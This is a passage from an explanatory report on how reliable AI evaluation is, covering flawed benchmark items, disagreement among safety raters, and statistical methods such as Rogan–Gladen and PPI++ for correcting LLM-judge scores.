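More careful construction has not prevented such errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and writes a fix, which a program tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three software experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

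OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Another team rechecked every issue the reviewers found. In 59.4% of the 138 problems, the tests or the problem description had a serious flaw.

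| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem never mentions |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the problem didn't ask for | 18.8% | The tests cover three bugs, but the description covers only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, and unfair tests cause failures, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 of the 138 audited problems, or 16.4% of all 500. The 362 unaudited problems could have tests with the opposite fault of letting wrong code pass, which an audit of failures would seldom find.

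Even a 16.4% share of flawed problems matters for the highest-scoring models. If no model could fairly pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. A model can still pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the project's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem didn't. The flawed tests therefore rewarded memorisation. They would also mislead anyone who used them to check an LLM judge, because a judge that accepted a correct fix would be marked wrong whenever the tests rejected that fix.

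OpenAI recommended that developers use the SWE-bench Pro benchmark instead. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. The model submits its answer as a short program, so a computer can check it without a judge. Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were right, and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

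The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The share was only slightly lower in the hardest tier, research-level mathematics, where 19 of 50 problems needed correction or removal. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news listing backlist, reports that scores rose afterwards while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

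The way people look for errors affects which ones they find. The ImageNet and SWE-bench studies both looked for errors where a model disagreed with the answer key. This takes little effort, but it misses cases where the model and the key are wrong in the same way. Correcting only the errors found this way tends to raise models' scores. A random sample of all the items, like the one used for MMLU, doesn't have this bias.

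Even a low overall rate of label errors can substantially distort a safety judge's measured performance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and raters label all 100 correctly but also label 45 (5%) of the 900 safe ones as harmful. A perfect judge would flag only 100 of the 145 responses labelled harmful, so its measured sensitivity would be 69%.

### How much people disagree about safety

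All of these corrections assumed that a right answer existed. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much people differ when judging safety. The dataset contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. Raters assessed the chatbot's last reply for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations.

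| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, from India and the US | 123, all from the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123, or 104 after quality checks |
| Expert safety labels | no | yes |

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, but in DICES-350 every rater assessed every conversation. Differences between groups of raters therefore can't come from seeing different conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

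If a rater answered "yes" to any of the detailed safety questions, the researchers counted that rater's overall verdict as unsafe. Under this broad standard, just over 60% of the individual verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. The standard covers some very mild replies. In a DICES-990 conversation reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), the user says they are fine and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to decide whether that reply was unsafe for any reason.

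Agreement also varied by race and ethnicity, though which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a standard measure of inter-rater reliability. On two other measures, based on how concentrated the votes were on one answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least, but only 13 multiracial raters remained after the quality checks. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics affect perceptions of safety more than others, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences of opinion from carelessness or badly designed questions.

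The largest gap was between the crowd and the company's own trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for raters. One expert labelled each DICES-350 conversation and five others verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. Using the expert labels instead of the crowd majority would therefore raise the reported unsafe rate by 26 percentage points. A judge that matched every expert label would agree with the crowd majority in only 66% of the conversations.

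A majority vote hides most of the disagreement among raters. With 104 raters, a 53 to 51 split and a unanimous vote can both produce the label "safe", and the label doesn't show whether the 51 came mostly from one group. If a third of raters found each conversation unsafe, a majority vote over a large panel would mark no conversation unsafe.

When a panel is small, its label depends partly on who was chosen to rate. If a third of all potential raters would call a response unsafe, a panel of three drawn at random would label it unsafe by majority vote 26% of the time, and two such panels would give different labels 38% of the time. A judge could therefore be scored right or wrong on that response depending on which three people rated it.

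### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some disagreement exists within a single rater, who may find two verdicts reasonable but has to pick one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and compare two ways of asking for a verdict. The rater selects one option under forced choice, and every option they consider reasonable under response-set elicitation.

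They model the forced-choice ratings of an item as

O = F(Eθ*),

where θ* is the distribution of the response sets that raters would endorse if they were careful, E describes their slips, and F describes how they choose one option when they would accept several. Evaluators usually see only O. The paper proves that even if raters make no slips, O is not enough to recover θ* when the available options can't express "both are reasonable". More raters don't help, because each one leaves out the same information.

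An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a comparison of two judges. Raters must label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. Suppose a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic" with probability β = 0.3. If a share q of raters choose "toxic", the share who would accept it is q + β(1 − q).

| Comments | Raters who choose "toxic" | Raters who would accept "toxic" | Judge A | Judge B |
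|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 harmless | 0% | 30% | not toxic | not toxic |
| 30 borderline | 30% | 51% | not toxic | toxic |
| 10 plainly toxic | 100% | 100% | toxic | toxic |

1. The evaluators take the majority of the forced choices as the label. Only the 10 plainly toxic comments count as toxic.
2. They compare the judges with these labels. Judge A agrees on all 100 comments and Judge B on 70, so they select Judge A.
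3. The judge's actual job is to block any comment that at least half of raters would accept calling toxic. By that standard 40 comments are toxic.
4. Judge B makes the right decision on all 100 comments and Judge A on only 70. The evaluators have selected the worse judge.

Guerdan and colleagues found the same reversal using five commercial LLMs as judges on Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One forced-choice option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so some raters who picked it could plausibly have accepted "toxic" as well. Nobody had asked them whether they would, so the researchers tried several values of β. The table gives the share of comments on which each judge made the same allow-or-block decision as the raters, using a 50% threshold.

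| β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Agreement with the majority label selects Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every row, because the forced choices never change. That selection is right at β = 0.2 or below, but at β = 0.3 it is wrong by 29 points, which gives the paper's headline figure of 34% worse performance (0.29 / 0.84). Mistral Small goes from almost never matching the raters to always matching them purely because of an assumption about what they would have accepted. The case study therefore shows that forced choices can mislead, but not whether they did for these comments.

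The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. Judges selected with the standard approach performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

The reversal is most likely when people and judges choose differently in cases where both verdicts seem acceptable. If raters who accept both verdicts usually choose "not toxic", and a judge that also accepts both usually chooses "toxic", they count as disagreeing even though they read the comment the same way. In simulations, this affected the selection of judges more than ordinary rater error did, even at a rater error rate of 30%. Rater error matters more for the aggregate score. When the errors favoured one verdict, they significantly distorted the estimated share of toxic outputs, which is the same kind of figure as an attack success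 rate.

One inexpensive remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. In the simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for selecting a judge as three without it.

### Whether contested labels can serve as ground truth

Safety labels can show that a judge is wrong when a claim specifies whose standard it uses, such as whether a response breaks a written policy or whether most adults in a given country would call it unsafe. A bare claim such as "12% of responses are unsafe" is much more vulnerable to the objection that labels are only opinions and that a judge which disagrees with them has not made an error. DICES supports that objection, since experts and the crowd would have reported very different percentages for the same conversations.

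Adjudication suits claims about whether responses follow a particular policy, because it gives each response a single label under that policy. That label may differ from the public's view, and the expert labels in DICES often did.

Narrower definitions prevent some disagreement between raters. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, distinguishes ambiguity, where the rater lacks context, from vagueness, where the concept is poorly defined. A request for the lethal dose of a drug is ambiguous if the rater doesn't know whether a nurse or a distressed teenager sent it, and more context would help. The term "harmful" is vague, and a rule about dosages would help. Neither more context nor a clearer rule resolves disagreement between raters who understand the case and the rule in the same way but have different values. A very narrow definition can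 also leave out much of the harm that the evaluators care about, even if it is easy to apply.

For claims about what people think, evaluators can keep the labels as distributions. The record for a response would be "33% of raters said unsafe" instead of "safe", and the judge would have to predict that percentage. This needs many more ratings, because the standard error of a 33% share is about 15 percentage points with 10 raters and under 5 with 104. The choice of metric also matters, because KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. On Civil Comments with β = 0, one order selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other selected Mistral Small, which matched the raters' decisions on 6% of comments.

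Whichever labels they use, evaluators can treat the raters' agreement with one another as a limit on what a judge's agreement with them can show. If a third of raters call a response unsafe, two raters chosen at random agree about it 56% of the time (1/9 + 4/9). A judge that returns "safe" agrees with a random rater 67% of the time, the highest rate possible for that response. A judge can therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with one another just by giving the most common verdict, which doesn't make it better than they are at judging safety. Across a set of responses, the highest possible agreement with a random rater is the average of max(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of raters who call each response unsafe. If that average is 80%, a judge at 79% can improve by at most one percentage point on those labels, but the same score would be poor on trivia questions where raters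 almost always agree.

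## What statistical theory says a judge score can show

Once evaluators have decided whose labels to use, they can estimate how far a judge's total is likely to be from the total those labels would give. The method comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The method treats the labels as correct, so any errors in them carry over into the result.

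### From the judge's total to the true rate

Suppose a judge sorts responses into "harmful" (positive, in this case) and "safe". Let θ be the share that is truly harmful and p the share that the judge flags. The judge catches a share q1 of the harmful responses (its sensitivity), which contributes q1·θ to p. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − q0 of the safe ones, where q0 is its specificity, and that contributes (1 − q0)(1 − θ). Adding the two gives

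p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests. Evaluators estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set of labelled responses not used to tune the judge.

The correction can be large, and it can raise or lower the estimated rate. If a judge flags 45% of responses, the true rate is about 59% if q1 = 0.75 and q0 = 0.98, but only about 11% if q1 = 0.85 and q0 = 0.60. Without labels, evaluators can't tell these cases apart. The true rate could even be 1%, if the judge caught every harmful response and wrongly flagged 44% of the safe ones, or 99%, if it caught 45% of the harmful responses and never flagged a safe one. Grading more responses measures p more precisely, but it still leaves one equation with three unknowns (the true rate, q1 and q0).

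The raw score is right only where missed cases and false alarms cancel, at θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge of correctness, where "positive" means correct, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. Its raw score is too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above 75%. It also narrows the gap between models, so two models with true accuracies of 60% and 80% would score 66% and 78%.

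### When harm is rare

When harmful responses are rare, a judge's precision falls, as it did for Judge B, and its raw score can be badly wrong. The table shows a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 grading 10,000 responses.

| | Half are harmful | 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Safe responses flagged | 500 of 5,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
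| Precision | 90% | about 8% |
| Raw score (share flagged) | 50% | 10.8% |

The raw score is exactly right in the first column and almost eleven times too high in the second. Because of false alarms, this judge would report an attack success rate of 10% even if no attack succeeded.

Correcting the score at such low rates requires a very precise estimate of specificity. With the true specificity of 0.90, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a score of 10.8% to 1%. With an estimate of 0.91 it gives 2.2%, and with 0.89 it gives −0.3%.

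### Why high agreement is not enough

A judge's agreement with human labels only loosely limits the error in a model's overall score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can be wrong about the score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 90% agreement, the score could be 10 points too high for one model and 10 points too low for another, so the ranking is certain only if the models' true scores differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing their order would take agreement above 99%. These limits describe the worst case, and the order stays correct if the judge's errors are similar for both models.

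The errors are unlikely to be similar when the judge is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and evaluators use its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. Whenever a model and the judge are both wrong, they have chosen the same option, so the model's wrong answer is marked correct. Model A therefore scores 95 and Model B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs for two-option questions if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, to grade ten leading models. The ranking changed considerably but didn't fully reverse.

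Errors can also cancel, which makes the total more accurate than the individual verdicts. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used an LLM judge to decide whether products, films and businesses recommended by other LLMs were in a catalogue. On 201 hand-labelled items, the judge wrongly marked 16 as missing and 8 as present, so its estimate of the share in the catalogue was only 4 percentage points too low. Ravikumar chose the judge for this small net error, and found that F1, a common measure that combines precision and sensitivity, barely distinguished good methods from bad ones. But how far the errors cancel depends on the mix of items, so the same judge could have a much larger net error if many more of the recommended items were missing from the catalogue.

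### How uncertain a corrected score is

A corrected score has two sources of sampling error. The evaluators judged only a sample of the model's possible responses, and they estimated the judge's error rates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues combine the two in an approximate variance:

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²,

where n is the number of responses that only the judge graded, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of positive and negative calibration labels. An approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. (The published interval also makes small adjustments for sets with few labels.)

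For the two judges that flagged 45%, suppose n is 5,000 and the calibration set has 100 harmful and 100 safe responses. Evaluators who took either judge's verdicts as correct would report 45% ± 1.4 points. The corrected results are 59% ± 7 points for the first judge and 11% ± 19 points for the second, so the second result is compatible with a harmful rate anywhere from 0% to 30%. Judging a hundred times as many responses would hardly narrow these margins, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the calibration labels. The first judge's margin would fall only from 7.3 points to 7.0.

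In simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that their 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few accuracy values where the judge's errors cancelled out.

Evaluators can narrow the interval by choosing which kind of response to label. Lee and colleagues first collect a pilot of, for example, 10 labels of each kind to get rough error rates, and then aim for

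m0 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))·m1.

The first judge rarely flags a safe response but misses a quarter of the harmful ones, so its sensitivity is harder to estimate. The formula assigns about 149 of the 200 labels to harmful responses and 51 to safe ones, which reduces the margin from 7.3 points to 6.3. In the rare-harm example, it assigns about eight labels to safe responses for each label it assigns to a harmful one. Evaluators who spend most of their budget searching for harmful examples there would learn too little about the false alarms that dominate the score. Nobody knows a response's label before a person reads it, so evaluators can only aim for these proportions.

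They could also ignore the judge and use the same labels to estimate the harm rate directly from a random sample. Lee and colleagues show when this is more precise. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and both below about 0.85, direct labelling always beats the Rogan–Gladen correction, even with unlimited judge verdicts. If both are 0.9, the correction is better only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues also tested seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct labelling, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

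The same uncertainty affects claims that a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit α into the share of outputs the judge would flag if the model failed at that rate, α′ = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1)·α. They then lower the pass mark to allow for both kinds of sampling error, so a model at the limit has only a small chance of passing.

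Their formula can produce a test that even a model with no harmful responses would normally fail. Suppose a judge catches 32 of 40 harmful calibration responses and wrongly flags 24 of 160 safe ones. If the limit on harmful responses is 5% and the judge scores 10,000 responses, α′ is 18.3%, and the pass mark that keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model at 5% is 13.8%. A model with no harmful responses would have about 15% flagged, which is above the pass mark. If people labelled 200 of a model's responses directly, the model could pass with up to four harmful ones.

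### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a judge's overall flag rate without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a judge flags 30% of all responses. People label 200 responses chosen at random from the same pool and flag 20% of them, while the judge flags 28% of the same 200. The judge's rate is 8 points too high on the labelled responses, so the simple PPI estimate subtracts 8 points from 30% and gives 22%.

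The same estimate can be written as the human rate plus a correction, 20% + (30% − 28%). A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the correction by a weight λ:

θ̂ = 20% + λ·(30% − 28%).

A weight λ of 0 leaves out the judge, and a weight of 1 gives simple PPI. Evaluators choose λ to minimise the variance, so an informative judge gets more weight than a poor one.

The example doesn't include a breakdown of the judge's errors, so the comparison of methods below uses the counts from the certification example, where the judge caught 32 of 40 harmful responses and flagged 24 of 160 safe ones. It also assumes that the evaluators have another 10,000 responses with only judge verdicts.

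| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw total | 30% | ± 0.9 points, ignoring its errors |
| 200 human labels alone | 20% | ± 5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 23% | ± 8.0 |
| Simple PPI | 22% | ± 5.5 |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.5) | 21% | ± 4.5 |

Simple PPI is no more precise here than the labels alone, and Rogan–Gladen is less precise. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that simple PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen when samples are large and the judge is imperfect. For yes/no verdicts, the best-tuned PPI++ reaches the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve under their assumptions. In effect, it gives each unlabelled response the percentage of labelled responses with the same verdict that people flagged, then takes the average. That percentage is 57% for responses the judge flagged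 (32 of 56) and 6% for the others (8 of 144), and the average is the same 21%.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair) as labels. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information about which model people preferred. PPI++ reduced the width to 27–30 points. But the standard formula would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points from the labeled votes alone, so these judges, which did only moderately better than chance, apparently did not reduce the number of labels needed.

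PPI's greater precision depends on the labelled responses being a random sample of those being scored. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets. The difference matters when the calibration set has a higher share of harmful responses. Suppose the true rate is 23%, but half the calibration responses are harmful. The judge in the table would flag 47.5% of the calibration set, 2.5 points below the human-labelled rate of 50%. Simple PPI would add 2.5 points to the judge's 30%, giving 32.5%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 23%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the share of correct answers in simulated calibration sets.

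Evaluators who can label a random sample of the responses they are scoring should therefore use PPI++. If they have only an oversampled or older labeled set, Rogan–Gladen is safer, provided the judge makes errors at the same rate on that set as on the responses being scored.

### When correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by q0 + q1 − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and safe responses equally often. At J = 0, the judge's total is the same whatever the true rate, so the formula cannot recover the true rate. At J = 0.1, a one-point error in the measured total becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. PPI++ avoids this problem by giving a poor judge little weight and relying on the human labels.

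Correction can also fail if one class has too few labels. Ravikumar tried Rogan–Gladen on recommendations from the MovieLens film catalogue, where the judge had put the share of non-existent titles at 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% for four LLMs. Three corrected rates fell below zero. Ravikumar blames the calibration set, which contained only three titles that weren't in the catalogue. The set also had too few real titles. His figures imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of 40, so its estimated false-alarm rate was 2.5%, higher than three of the four raw rates. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 0.4% to 13%, which is too wide to tell whether any of the LLMs' true rates was above zero. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as his main result.

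Using one model's error rates to correct another model's score can be worse than not correcting it. Rogan–Gladen doesn't require labels from the model being scored, so one calibration set could serve every model, but the judge may miss one model's errors more often than another's. Suppose J is 0.3, half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge wrongly accepts 5 points more of its incorrect answers than the calibration set suggests. This raises the raw accuracy by 2.5 points, and dividing by J increases this error to 8.3 points.

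*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
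| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the raw error much worse, and its interval strongly favored the wrong model. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the better model's lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. Fiedler advises doubting every estimate when the judge is this poor. PPI++ would not have solved the problem of shared labels either, because it is unbiased with another model's labels only when its weight is 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

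Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using one correction for both models, but a small difference does not prove that doing so is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet shared Rogan–Gladen gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points even though the models were almost level. Estimating the difference also requires labels for both models, which is much of the work that sharing was meant to avoid.

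### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no unbiased method can use its verdicts to reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts it gives. Evaluators therefore can't use a judge to replace most of their human labels for the models that are hardest to evaluate.

How much a judge reduces the number of human labels needed depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and those labels. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best unbiased method makes each human label as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, so half as many labels are needed when ρ² = 0.5. For yes/no verdicts, ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)), which gives the results below.

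| Sensitivity and specificity | Share of responses that are harmful | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.85 | 20% | about 300 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 50% | about 560 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 1% | about 214 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 1% | about 390 |

A judge that is right 90% of the time saves many labels when half the responses are harmful, but almost none when 1% are.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of 1,000 questions and the judge's verdicts are also wrong on 10%. If the judge catches all 100 failures, its 100 errors must all be false alarms, so half of its 200 flags are wrong. If it misses 20 failures, it has 80 correct flags and 80 false alarms. At these rates, half of the flags are wrong however many failures the judge misses, and evaluators need human labels to find out which. In the best case, where the judge catches every failure, 200 human labels combined with its verdicts estimate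 the failure rate as precisely as 360 human labels alone. That figure approaches 400 as the model's and judge's error rates fall together toward zero.

The limit holds for yes/no scores, and Dorner and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for judges that return a continuous score. It depends on how accurately the judge grades, so a weaker model with a verified answer key may still save more than half the labels. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, judges rarely saved more than half the labels, and did so only when leading models graded much weaker ones. The theorem concerns how precisely a total can be estimated, so a judge can still save much of the reading when the aim is to find some failures to examine.

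### Using bounds on the judge's error rates

The label-saving limit applies only to unbiased methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trades a small bias for lower variance. The method chooses the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate (1 − q0) that together make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. It restricts the judge's error rates to set bounds, so a few unusual labels cannot pull them to implausible values.

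This method requires only bounds on the error rates, but it still requires labels because Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from labelled responses, using the central 75% of the range that the labels make plausible. For the judge that caught 32 of 40 harmful responses and flagged 24 of 160 safe ones, the bounds would be roughly 71–86% for sensitivity and 12–19% for the false-positive rate. More labels make the bounds narrower.

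The researchers used SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety labels, to estimate how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The bounds reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by about 9% compared with the best existing methods, roughly the reduction that 10% more labels would give. A version that also grouped responses by the judge's confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

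The bounds can also make the estimate worse. A 75% range excludes the true value about a quarter of the time, and Shen and colleagues prove that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values causes a bias that more data doesn't remove. When failures are rare, a wrong false-positive rate biases the estimate most. The proof covers fixed values, not ranges calculated from labels that the method then reuses, so the evidence for the full method comes from experiments.

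Evaluators with no labels for the current model could still calculate a range for the true rate from bounds on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If a judge flags 45% of responses, and its sensitivity is between 0.75 and 0.85 and its specificity between 0.90 and 0.98, the true rate must be between 47% and 59%. Those bounds have to come from labels on comparable responses. If specificity could be as low as 0.60, the range would start at 11%.

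## Experiments that change the reference answer

The statistical corrections above take a judge's error rates as given, but those rates also depend on what the judge receives. Many benchmarks give it a reference answer, which readers can easily take as proof that the score measures correctness. Several research teams have tested this assumption by changing only the reference and keeping the questions, responses and human labels fixed.

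### Finance questions graded by experts

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues wanted hard questions with unambiguous answers for *No Free Labels* (2025, revised April 2026). Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions, arranged in 80 two-part conversations, with a worked answer to each. Each question and its answer took about an hour to write and verify. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a business's 2023 accounts if the business pays $3,000 on 1 April 2023 and $9,000 in each of the next two years. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total over two years and charges nine months of it, $7,875, to 2023, so a response that reports the $3,000 paid that year is wrong.

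The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which supplies reference answers written by GPT-4. Fifteen of the 40 references were faulty. Some gave the wrong final answer, and others reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The researchers corrected these references before continuing.

Six models each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and marked it incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers then dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict, which makes the judges look more accurate than they would if those responses were included.

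Five of the models also served as judges. In single grading, the judge decided whether one response was correct. In pairwise grading, it chose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, once in each order, and a changed choice counted as a tie. The reference in the judge's prompt varied:

- none at all
- the judge's own unchecked answer to the question
- the verified human answer
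- a wrong version of the human answer, edited to change the conclusion but keep the style
- a random reference that belonged to another question.

The judges had also taken the test, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and graders in pairwise grading.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
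|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | no | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

When GPT-4o judged with its own answer as the reference, it agreed closely with the graders on questions it could answer (0.86) but hardly at all on the 60 or so, out of 200, that it couldn't (0.16). A human reference raised the second figure to 0.83. A correct reference also made up for a weaker judge. In single grading over all questions, the small Qwen model reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without any.

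The grading procedure probably exaggerates the contrast a little. Under the guidelines, graders had to treat the reference as correct even if they noticed an error in it. The judge with a human reference used the same text, so if that text was wrong, both would make the same mistake and count as agreeing. A wrong reference could also put a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in the "no" row, where GPT-4o's correct verdicts would look like errors. Such cases should be few because experts had verified the references.

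All the judges date from 2024. A current model would answer more of these questions correctly, which would leave fewer in the "no" rows. But benchmark developers keep writing questions that the leading models fail, and a judge from the same generation as those models is likely to fail many of them too.

### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues compared all the kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o could answer, pooling the five judges.

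| Reference | Kappa with the human graders |
|---|---|
| Human, verified | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified by people | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

Judges did much worse with a wrong reference than with none, and worse even than with an unrelated one. The difference in their performance between human references and verified GPT-4o references is small enough to be due to chance. Whether anyone checked the reference seems to matter much more than who wrote it, so evaluators can save time by having a model draft the answers and experts verify them. Model-drafted references carry a risk, because judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than other models' responses, and this bias was larger when the reference was the judge's own answer.

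If the judges had followed every wrong reference, they would have rejected almost every response, and their kappa would have been close to 0. Their actual kappa was 0.21 because they still accepted some correct responses. Usually they did so by mistake, for example by claiming that a response matched the reference when it didn't. In a few cases, a judge pointed out the reference's error in its explanation and graded the response correctly.

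The faulty MT-Bench references could lower a model's published score even when its answers are correct. Suppose a model answers all 40 questions correctly and the judge follows the references exactly. If all 15 faulty references had the wrong final answer, the model would score 62.5%. The actual drop would be smaller because some of the 15 had bad reasoning but a correct final answer.

### Swapping in a false answer

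In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a reference answer conflicts with what the judge learned in training. They tested 13 judges on about 3,450 factual questions from four datasets.

1. Take the question and its original answer. For "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?", this is Shere Khan.
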